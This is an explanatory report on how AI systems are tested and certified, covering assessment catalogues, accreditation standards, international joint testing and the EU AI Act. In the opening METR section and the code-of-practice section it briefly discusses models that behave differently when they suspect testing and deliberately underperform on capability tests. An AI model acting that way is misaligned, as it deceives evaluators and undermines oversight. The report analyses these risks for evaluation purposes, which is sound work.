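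On 20 October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR examined how well Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this conclusion was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

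METR's reason for agreeing affects how long the conclusion can remain valid. A claim that a model behaves well depends on its behaviour in tests carrying over to real use, which is doubtful if the model often suspects it is being tested. A claim that it cannot cause a catastrophe depends more on good elicitation and hard enough tasks, although a model that recognised an ability test might also deliberately underperform. As models improve, the argument from limited ability gets weaker, and developers will need better evidence about behaviour to replace it.

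METR was also not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reviewer of such a claim therefore needs access to the unpublished evidence as well.

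## Turning test results into an assessment others can repeat

METR had to judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, and an auditor who certifies an AI system has much the same job. Suppose the scratch detector missed only one of 473 scratched parts, which is enough to show that it finds at least 99 percent of them. The auditor still has to decide whether those parts came from the application domain, whether a worker can stop the line in time, and whether the manual warns customers about green parts. An assessment catalogue is a structured list of such questions and the evidence needed to answer them. If the catalogue is good, a second auditor who sees the same evidence should reach the same verdict.

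### Measured answers and judged answers

Schweighofer and colleagues describe a catalogue with 13 functional sections that follow a system from the first idea to daily use. Separate parts cover software security, and ethics and data protection. The table gives one typical mistake from TÜV Austria's audits for each functional section. The last column roughly separates answers that an auditor can measure from answers that rest on judgement.

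| Section | Typical mistake | Basis of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use case | The goal is unrealistic, or a few expert rules would do the job | Judgement |
| 2. Requirements and risks | Nobody has considered malicious users or the system's class under the AI Act | Judgement |
| 3. Application domain | The definition ignores countries where the product will be on sale | Judgement |
| 4. Data collection | Some groups in the domain hardly appear in the data | Both |
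| 5. Data analysis | Several features contain the same information | Measurement |
| 6. Data preparation | Developers turn categories into numbers that do not suit the model | Judgement |
| 7. Model development | Nobody can explain why a simpler method would not have been enough | Judgement |
| 8. Quantitative inspection | The statistical test is missing or makes wrong assumptions | Measurement |
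| 9. Qualitative inspection | Developers study the successes and overlook the failures | Judgement |
| 10. Explainability | Users see an explanation of the output and take it as a sign of reliability | Judgement |
| 11. Operation | Nobody notices that the inputs have changed | Both |
| 12. Failure handling | The system keeps no record of when its fallback took over | Both |
| 13. Documentation | Nobody is responsible for it, and it has no history of changes | Judgement |

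A developer can easily make the mistake in section 6 by coding red as 1, blue as 2 and green as 3. A linear model will then treat green as three times red, although colours have no such order. In relation to section 10, auditors have also met developers who trusted an image model because an explanation method showed that it relied on the centre of the object. The explanation shows which part of the image influenced the model's answer, but not whether the answer was right.

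A good result in section 8 can lead developers to ignore a bad one in section 9. Auditors have seen developers disregard signs of a systematic weakness in studies of unusual cases because the overall score seemed sufficient. If all of the scratch detector's misses were on curved parts, the customer would still need to decide whether that was acceptable, even if the detector met the 99 percent requirement.

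The security part covers only the basics, and a system with relevant security risks needs a separate certificate under a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001. The ethics part starts with whether anyone should build the system at all. Auditors often have to find out where a system processes personal data and whether it can identify or track people.

Answers that depend on an auditor's judgement are harder to repeat than measurements. Suppose a catalogue has 40 questions that require judgement, and two auditors have a 95 percent chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. They will agree on all 40 only 13 percent of the time. If a single "no" means failure, one auditor may certify a system that the other rejects. A testing organisation can find out how often this happens by having two auditors assess the same system separately.

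Outsiders can't try this with the Austrian catalogue, because TÜV Austria has published an overview but not the full text. A second laboratory with the domain definition and the minimum values could repeat the statistical test, but it would not know the other questions or what counts as a sufficient answer to them.

There is less reason to keep the catalogue secret than test data, because a developer who knows that the auditor will ask for a history of changes will probably start keeping one. Some developers might write documents only to please the auditor, and TÜV Austria has a commercial reason to protect years of work. But it could still show the catalogue to other laboratories in confidence, which would be enough for a comparison.

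### Arguing from risks to evidence

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) describe how they tried out the public AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and how it works. The assessor first profiles the system, marks its boundary with the surrounding software and goes through its life cycle. The assessor then rates the possible harm in six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

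For each dimension with enough at stake, the assessor then builds an argument. For the reliability of the scratch detector, it might look like this:

- *Risk*: customers receive scratched parts, which rust.
- *Objective*: at most one part in 5,000 has an undetected scratch.
- *Criterion*: the detector finds at least 99 percent of scratched parts.
- *Measures*: the manufacturer tests the detector on random parts before release and checks a sample every week afterwards.
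- *Assessment*: the test result meets the criterion, and the weekly checks would reveal a decline soon enough.

Finally, the assessor compares the dimensions, because a measure that improves one may harm another. For example, photographs stored for the weekly checks might show workers, which would raise a data protection issue.

Only the criterion and the test result are numbers here. The assessor has to judge whether the list of risks is complete and what counts as "soon enough". The first rating is also a judgement, and it determines which evidence the assessor collects. If one assessor rates the need for transparency as low and another as medium, only the second will examine it in detail. The Austrian catalogue follows the life cycle instead, which makes it harder to drop a topic at the start, but auditors may spend time on questions that hardly matter for the system.

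### An emotion detector that failed, then passed

Autischer and colleagues applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to part of an art installation shown in New York in 2018. A webcam records a viewer's face, a model classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the classification determines how the film on the screen continues. The exact model was not public, so the assessors assumed it was an unchanged version of EmoPy, an open-source program. They worked from articles, videos and code. The former lead developer answered some questions, but no team was left to supply missing documents or correct faults.

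The assessors rated four dimensions as medium risk and examined two of them, reliability and fairness. On reliability, they concluded that the system performed well enough and could earn a certificate after better testing and documentation. The system failed on fairness because nobody had defined which groups to compare or how to compare them.

The catalogue was detailed enough that the assessors were unlikely to overlook a topic, but some of its questions were nearly identical, and it gave no guidance on how to answer them. It relies on documentation and does not require the assessor to examine the code, so a company can keep its code secret, but the verdict is then only as reliable as the documents.

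In their next study, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the model and ran it. Its confidence in its answers was only about 27 percent, when assigning equal probability to all four emotions would give 25 percent. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible answers, was 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four answers. The original documentation had reported accuracy and common confusions, which did not reveal this low confidence.

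The researchers then used the catalogue as a guide to improve the system. They trained a larger network, added a third collection of faces, and simulated poor lighting and head coverings. They also labelled the faces by gender, race and age, using software that estimates these from a photograph. Then they assessed their own work:

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
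| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The improved version passed on both dimensions, but another assessor could have failed it on the same figures. The minimum accuracy was 60 percent, and the researchers do not explain how they chose it. The system met this minimum overall but reached only 54.9 percent on blurred images and 45.6 percent for people aged 70 and over. The researchers accepted the result for blurred images because the installation's operators can control the image quality, and the result for older people because they could not find more training data and older people were not the main audience. Accuracy also ranged from about 62 percent for African-American faces to nearly 70 percent for Caucasian ones. The researchers called this gap acceptable without stating how large a gap they would allow.

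These may be reasonable decisions for an art installation. To make them repeatable, the assessors would have had to write down before the test which groups and conditions must reach 60 percent and how large a gap they would allow.

The higher confidence is also only partly an improvement. If the figures are averages over all answers, the original was far less confident than its accuracy justified, and the new version is overconfident by about 10 points. The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the test images along with the model. The rebuilt model may also not have been a close copy, since the first study reports 15,640 parameters for the original and the second reports about 1,700 for the rebuilt version.

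Together, the two studies are good evidence that the catalogue is useful during development, when a team can still fix the problems it finds. They are weaker evidence that the catalogue leads to a dependable verdict, because the same people built the improved system, set its pass mark and graded it.

### How much work an assessment takes

Autischer and colleagues call the Fraunhofer catalogue time-consuming but do not say how many hours it takes. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures for another method, in which an outside assessor interviews people in every role, from managers to those whom the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of development on four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for how the team worked and for what it produced. The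 final report also has four possible grades, the lowest of which means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

The researchers tried the method on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. Each interview took one to two hours, for a total of 4 to 8 hours for the first system and 7 to 14 for the second.

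The interviews uncovered problems that no test set would have shown. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the firm was doing something with AI. One of the tool's designers said the team was building something "that no one was asking for". A staff member who was meant to use the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

A complete assessment would take longer than the trials did, because the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. The trials were therefore a much better test of the questions about how teams work than of the grading of what teams produce. One system was also no longer in use, and people had forgotten details or left.

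Assessors can also disagree about the grades. On one question, a system is "basic" if it follows some existing best practices and "intermediate" if it follows most of them, and two assessors may count differently. The researchers presented the method to six experts, who mostly found it clear and usable. Three thought errors could arise, for example from differences in assessors' skills and judgement. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. The accounting firm PwC, which sells such services, sponsored the research centre that funded part of the work.

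Interviews can be a small part of the total effort. Inspectors need 167 hours to label parts for the scratch detector, about 12 times as long as the longest set of interviews here. To quote a reliable price, a testing organisation would have to keep its own record of the hours spent on each section of a catalogue, including the time the developer's staff spend finding documents.

### What accreditation demands

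A buyer usually can't check the work behind a certificate, but can ask whether the testing organisation is accredited. The two most relevant standards are ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for organisations that certify products.

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must work impartially, employ competent staff and show that its methods are fit for their purpose. It must also evaluate measurement uncertainty, check its equipment and software, and keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the test under nearly the same conditions. For the scratch detector, those records would include the model version, the photographs, the labels, the camera settings and the instructions for drawing the sample.

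ISO/IEC 17065 covers how a certifier gets from evidence to a certificate. The certifier may not design or sell the products it certifies, or advise clients on them. A company that has helped a developer improve a detector therefore can't certify that detector. The person who decides on the certificate must not have carried out the evaluation, so that someone without a stake in the evaluation reviews it. Any tests the certifier relies on must meet the applicable requirements of ISO/IEC 17025.

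Neither standard contains a test method for AI or sets a minimum level of performance, so an accredited laboratory could competently run a test that measures the wrong thing. A buyer also has to check what an accreditation covers. When Schweighofer and colleagues published their white paper in September 2025, the Austrian scheme was not accredited, and its certificate stated only that a system met TÜV Austria's own catalogue. The schemes that were accredited then focused on management practices or on single technical aspects. In January 2026 UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, granted the standards organisation BSI what the trade association BMTA calls the world's first accreditation for certifying AI. UKAS had been working on accreditation for AI management systems since at least 2024. A management system certificate concerns a company's procedures and does not show that its detector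 finds scratches.

### When laboratories test the same model

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of others where this is possible and appropriate, as Eurachem's *External quality assurance* sets out. The formal version is proficiency testing, in which an organiser gives several laboratories the same item and judges their results by criteria fixed in advance. A common score is

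z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. If the score is below −3 or above 3, the laboratory has to look for a fault.

Government institutes came close to such a comparison in late 2024, when teams from the United States, the UK and Singapore tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B. The results appear in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, published under the network's earlier name. One benchmark was GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and another was SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer:

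| Institute | GSM8K, accuracy | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

Singapore's first result on GSM8K was 89.9 percent. If an organiser had set a reference value of 96 percent and a spread of 1 point, that result would have had a z-score of −6.1. The three teams shared their code and logs and found that the discrepancy arose because their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed different lengths for its reasoning. After correction, Singapore's z-score would have been 0.2. A laboratory working alone could easily have published the first result without suspecting a fault.

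The UK and US results still differ by 1.6 points, or about 21 answers. Both teams asked the same 1,319 GSM8K questions, so the choice of questions cannot explain the difference. The stated margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points don't show that the difference could be chance, because they match the standard errors for treating those questions as a random sample. One possible cause is the set of worked examples in the prompt, since the US and Singapore used the same set and the UK used a different one.

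The 9.4-point gap on SQuAD 2.0 came from differences in prompting, not from a fault. The US team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the UK and Singapore teams gave basic instructions. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries. Laboratories that want comparable verdicts therefore have to agree on how much elicitation to do, or report results for several levels of effort.

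The exercise was not a proficiency test, because it had no criteria fixed in advance and only three participants, who corrected their work together. The network later ran two larger exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes the second, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents. One part of it used 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged them alongside human annotators.

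For that part, Singapore ran the main tests and the other members translated tasks and checked the results in their own languages. This was a sensible way to compare languages, but it could not show whether nine laboratories would get the same scores. The human annotators could also see the model judges' verdicts, which may have influenced them and made the models look more accurate as judges. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran tests in the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of the members' roles in the three exercises, found no later published exercise.

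A proficiency test for the scratch detector would be fairly simple to organise. Each laboratory would get the same locked model and written domain definition, draw and label its own parts, and report the accuracy with its uncertainty. Because the parts would differ, the organiser would have to allow for sampling error in σ. Differences between results larger than sampling error would point to the laboratories' reading of the definition, their labels or their software.

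### Checking the testers' software

Singapore's first result shows how a fault in the testing software can change a score. The German specification DIN SPEC 92006, *Requirements for AI testing tools*, appeared in February 2026. Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues (2026) note in *Künstliche Intelligenz* that a German road map for standards had called for criteria for such tools in 2022. Maximilian Poretschkin, lead author of the Fraunhofer catalogue, co-wrote the specification.

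DIN lists nine requirements for testing tools. A tool must serve its intended purpose and work correctly, reliably and reproducibly. It must also be documented, produce traceable results, protect against falsification and loss of data, and be restricted to authorised users. Three recommendations cover automation, configuration and compatibility with other tools. The specification also introduces "tool cards", short profiles that include what a tool tests, which data it needs and how much access to the model it requires. A laboratory could use them to see, for example, that a tool needs the model's weights, which a developer may refuse to share.

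A temporary consortium wrote the document, so it was quicker to produce than a full standard but has less authority. DIN also excludes tools for checking a system's documentation and for testing AI systems relevant to safety and health at work.

Assessors increasingly use AI themselves, for instance to read long technical files. In March 2026 the British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, published guidance on this, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*. It explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new ones. An accredited organisation has to tell its accreditation body when it introduces AI into its assessments, and explain what the system does, what data went into it and how far staff rely on it.

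The necessary precautions depend on the task. An assessor who uses a program to translate routine emails mainly has to keep them confidential. A mistake in translating a technical file could affect the verdict, so the assessor has to validate the program and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Under current accreditation rules, an AI system may not make the final decision on conformity, however well it performs.

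A language model that checks documents for a Fraunhofer assessment would fall under this guidance but outside DIN SPEC 92006. The assessor would have to design the validation, for example by giving the model 50 old files with known gaps and counting the gaps it finds. If the files were chosen independently and the model found every gap, the assessor could be 95 percent confident only that it misses something in fewer than about 6 percent of such files.

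## What law and standards require of tests

The Austrian and Fraunhofer catalogues are voluntary, and the organisations behind them chose the questions themselves. From 2 December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require providers of many high-risk systems to test them and show that they meet its requirements. A provider is the company or authority that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The requirements are broadly worded and the Act contains no test method, so testers also need the accompanying standards that engineers are now writing.

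### How EU product law divides the work

In EU product law, legislators set the aims, engineers write standards that explain how to reach them, and a conformity assessment checks the product. For example, a law might require that small parts of a toy do not come loose, while a standard specifies how hard a tester has to pull on a doll's eyes. Legislators then do not have to amend the law when toy makers switch to a new glue.

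For AI, the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, does the work. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and, if the review is positive, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the product meets the law unless they find evidence that it does not. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits this presumption to the requirements the standard covers.

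Providers may ignore the standards and prove another way that they comply with the law. They would then have to defend their own method, and some would lose the right to assess their own product.

### What the Act asks of a high-risk system

Articles 9, 10 and 15 are the most important for testers. The European Commission's *Article 9*, *Article 10* and *Article 15* contain the current text.

Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Tests must help the provider choose the right measures against these risks and ensure that the system performs consistently. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic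 thresholds" that suit its purpose, which comes close to a minimum performance requirement. For example, the provider of a program that sorts job applications might decide in advance that the program may wrongly reject no more than 2 percent of qualified applicants in any age group.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties" and take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. Some of TÜV Austria's clients planned to train and test only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but sell their systems across Europe, which would probably violate this rule. Providers must also examine their data for biases that could harm people or discriminate against them.

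To check a system for bias, testers may need to know people's ethnic origin or state of health, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows providers to use such data if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias. The amendment extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers of other AI systems.

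Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figures. The provider must state the level of accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use. According to Recital 74, an explanatory passage of the Act, this information should be clear and not misleading. That should rule out advertising "98 percent accuracy" for the scratch detector that lets every part through. The article does not require the provider to give a margin of error or describe the test sample.

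The Act also categorises robustness problems differently from most machine-learning research. Its robustness rules cover errors, faults and inconsistencies, while its cybersecurity rules cover deliberate manipulation, such as putting stickers on road signs to mislead an AI system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses these provisions to bring the legal terms and the research closer together and to inform standards and measurement methods. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods with metrology authorities, the bodies responsible for accurate measurement, which implies that such methods are missing.

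### Who may assess the system, and from when

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, law enforcement and biometrics. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. An AI system that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires an outside assessment.

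The table applies these rules to systems from earlier sections:

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Program that sorts job applications | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Emotion detector | The provider, if it follows harmonised standards for all the requirements; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays | Usually a notified body, under the law on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
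| Camera that stops a machine when it sees a hand | Depends on the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission still has to add AI requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| Scratch detector for painted parts | Nobody, under the AI Act | – |

Under the first row, the provider of a program that decides who gets a job interview may assess it alone, even though the program can harm thousands of people. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need assessment by a notified body.

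The scratch detector is exempt because the amended Act no longer counts a system as a safety component if it serves only quality control unrelated to safety. Its requirements come from the contract with the customer. The exemption would not apply if a missed scratch could let a brake part rust through and endanger people.

Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. The AI Act keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also follows harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers cannot use the option until those standards or specifications exist, so the delay in writing standards may create extra work for notified bodies.

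Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for products under Annex I, mainly because the standards were late. Many of the national authorities were late too.

Older systems can remain exempt from the rules for longer. If a provider puts a recruitment program on the market on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. The passages on this grace period don't cover a model that is retrained on new data but otherwise unchanged. A lawyer could argue that the design is the same, even though a statistician would want a new test. Providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

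Notified bodies also need time to obtain designation under the AI Act. A body that already assesses medical devices may also assess the AI in them if an authority has checked its independence and competence, but it must apply for designation under the Act by late January 2028. The designation will specify the products and the technology that the body may assess. Systems that process images have a different code from those that process text, and agents come under a code for emerging technologies. A body that can test X-ray software therefore might not be allowed to assess a chatbot for patients.

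### Where the European standards stand

One standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole procedure. It describes the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Article 17 requires providers to specify which tests they carry out before, during and after development, and how often. An assessor can therefore check whether a company has a test procedure and follows it, but a company that does both could still have a poor detector.

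The standards that bear more directly on test results were still drafts in July 2026, when Luxembourg's standards portal published an overview, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026):

| Standard | Subject | What it asks of a test, or covers |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 (published) | Quality management | The provider has test procedures and follows them |
| prEN 18228 (draft) | Risk management | A test plan, monitoring of the tests and a report |
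| prEN 18284 (draft) | Data sets | Test data that are independent in meaning, according to a 2025 outline |
| prEN 18283 (draft) | Bias | A process for assessing bias in data sets, and measures of bias |
| prEN 18281 (draft) | Computer vision | Methods for evaluating accuracy |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Cybersecurity | Specifications for protecting AI systems |

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by then and was working on 35 more, but the overview lists only the major ones. Among these, only one European standard, on computer vision, has "accuracy" in its title, and none has "robustness", although Article 15 requires both of every high-risk system.

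CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May. It has a chapter on testing, including tests under real conditions. It requires providers to set objective criteria for the risks they accept, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One maker of recruitment software could therefore allow a wrongful rejection rate of 2 percent and another 10 percent, and both could follow the standard if each had justified its figure properly.

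The draft on data sets may do more for the quality of tests. Davenport (2025), then head of the working group, outlined the June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. One chapter covers the use of data sets, "especially semantic independence of testing data". If the final text keeps this idea, it could address overlap between test and training data that ordinary filters miss, such as the reworded test problems in the training data of the language model Olmo. Davenport also asked for help with measures of bias. The group had left out the rule on sensitive data, partly because nobody on the committee knew how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

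To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to publish the delayed standards without a final formal vote if the responses to the public enquiry are positive. Comments from the enquiry will then go into the next version instead of the first. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. Small drafting groups were also to finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus. The first editions may contain known faults, so testers who follow them may soon need to revise their procedures.

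### International standards for testing and for management

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC are developing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. Its overview, ISO's *Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), appeared in November 2025 and applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an established series on software testing, to AI systems. Testers start from a system's risks and choose test methods that suit those risks. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the testing company SGS, adds that Part 2 explains how to use established techniques for designing tests and for measuring how much of a system the tests cover.

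Part 3 covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. It reached the final approval stage in February 2026, according to ISO's *Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026). Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming. It was at an early stage in April 2025, according to ISO's *Testing of AI — Part 7*, and SGS still listed it as under development in January 2026. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Testing of AI — Part 2* also mentions a part on generative systems that people control with prompts.

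A laboratory could use the series to plan its work and produce test records that auditors recognise. The published descriptions include no minimum accuracy, so the laboratory would still need a threshold from another source. The parts of the series are not harmonised European standards, so following them gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

Buyers may confuse these documents with ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility for risks and reviews its work. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify these management systems. An auditor can certify the maker of the scratch detector under ISO/IEC 42001 without testing the detector.

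EN 18286 also concerns an organisation's procedures, but it follows the duties of the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable legal effect.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how providers can do this. Under the code, evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

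Internal validity means that a result is sound for the conditions of the test. Singapore's first score for Llama-3.1 on school mathematics lacked internal validity because the testing program did not always extract the model's answer correctly. External validity is in doubt if a model behaves well only because it recognizes the situation as a likely test. To make results reproducible, a provider has to record settings such as the prompt and the reasoning effort. The code also calls for serious efforts to elicit the model's capabilities and, in many cases, independent outside evaluators.

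These requirements for a test are better than any in Articles 9, 10 and 15, but the code sets no common pass mark, and each company decides which risks it accepts. The code also has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council say that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, though providers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

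The United States relies mainly on voluntary guidance. NIST's guides, such as the draft AI 800-2 on benchmarks, describe good practice in more technical detail than the AI Act does. However, some regulators require evidence in their own fields, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

### Documented process or measured quality

Nessler and colleagues criticized the draft Act in 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating it. They complained that it demanded a huge volume of documents but defined no testable level of quality. They argued that a certificate on that basis would give people false confidence in insufficiently tested systems. They also objected to the word "representative" because the draft never mentioned random sampling.

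TÜV AUSTRIA's *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems*, from November 2023, also rejected document-only assessments of risky systems. The company warned that the rules on representative data were so vague that different assessors could reach different verdicts. It called the fear of excessive testing costs a "bogus argument" because its own audits of complex models had stayed within economically justifiable limits, but it gave no figures. It recommended its own catalogue as a basis for regulation.

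Nessler and colleagues also object to rules about training data. Suppose the scratch detector misses scratches on curved parts, which make up 5 percent of production. Its developers might add photographs of curved parts until these made up half the training data. The training data would be less representative, but the detector would probably be better. Nessler and colleagues argue that developers should be free to do this and that only a test of the finished model can show whether it is accurate or fair.

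However, the Act's broad wording makes sense, because one law has to cover recruitment programs, X-ray software and border controls. The Directive on pressure equipment can prescribe a test at 1.43 times the maximum pressure because steel behaves the same way in a brewery and a hospital, but an error rate of 1 percent might be excellent for one AI system and disastrous for another. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* therefore argues for adjusting the duties to how severe and uncertain a risk is.

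AI also changes faster than legislation. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most of the duties for high-risk systems still do not apply. Performance figures set in 2021 would probably be far too low today for some tasks, and legislators would have had no basis for setting figures for others.

Testers cannot quantify some requirements. They can measure how often a recruitment program rejects qualified women, but they cannot calculate how much interference with a fundamental right is acceptable. They also need to use interviews or inspections to find out whether staff have the authority and time to overrule the program.

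Article 9 of the final Act requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set beforehand, so the criticism that the law demands only documents goes too far. The Commission's first draft from 2021 already contained nearly the same words. But Nessler and colleagues are right that the law does not set a level of quality, and the draft standard on risk management also leaves that to the provider. In 2025, Schweighofer and colleagues still described the Act as providing "only broad guidelines" and found no detailed scheme for conformity assessment.

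The objection about random sampling also still holds, because Article 10 does not mention it. An engineer who picked 400 "typical" parts by eye could claim that they were sufficiently representative. The article also allows data sets to meet the criteria in combination. Read literally, this could permit an unrepresentative test set if the training data made up for it, which makes no statistical sense, because a score depends only on the cases in the test. The rule on training data is less harmful than Nessler and colleagues feared, because data only have to be representative "in view of the intended purpose", and a developer could argue that the extra photographs of curved parts serve that purpose.

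The variety of AI uses is a good reason not to fix a minimum accuracy in the law, but a much weaker reason to leave open how providers must demonstrate the accuracy they have chosen. A standard could require every provider to describe the application domain, draw test cases at random or justify another method, and set the accuracy threshold and significance level before the test. These rules would work for both recruitment software and X-ray software, and each provider could still choose a threshold that suits the risk. An open-ended chatbot would need an exception for everything after the first prompt.

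Without such rules, an assessor may not know whether an ordinary test result is good enough to pass. Suppose a provider sets a threshold of 90 percent accuracy, tests 100 random cases and gets 94 right. With so few cases, a system whose true accuracy is below 90 percent could score this high by chance. Article 9 requires a "probabilistic" threshold but does not specify whether the score or the lower end of its confidence interval must exceed it. Two notified bodies could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same system, and both could defend their decision under the Act.

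## How testing organisations link research, industry and supervision

Two notified bodies will judge a recruitment program alike only if both follow the same rules, based on statistical theory. Developing such rules usually takes researchers to work out a method, companies with products to try it on, and authorities who can make it binding. Testing organisations such as the TÜV companies deal with all three, and they earn money from the tests.

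### What each side has and lacks

Researchers develop the methods but seldom have a commercial product to try them on. Autischer and colleagues, for example, had to use an art installation and rebuild its model themselves. A statistician who wants to know whether a sampling plan works for a detector in a paint shop needs access to the shop, and the owner has little reason to let an outsider publish the detector's error rate.

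Companies have the systems, the data and the engineers who know the production line, but they also benefit when their systems pass. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, reports a survey of 1,009 people in which 55 percent put most trust in independent testing organisations for safety tests and only 6 percent in the manufacturers. The survey comes from a TÜV study and measures public trust, not how well each group tests.

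Authorities can demand documents and take a product off the market, but they have few specialists. The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, has an office on the university campus in Saarbrücken with two AI units, one for the security of AI and one for assessment methods and consumer protection. The office had about 30 employees in November 2025, according to *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025). Other BSI teams work on AI too, but the agency could hardly test every high-risk system on the German market itself.

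Testing organisations have auditors, laboratories, customers and long experience writing procedures that another inspector can follow. For AI, they have had to get much of the statistical methodology from universities.

### From a paper to a routine test

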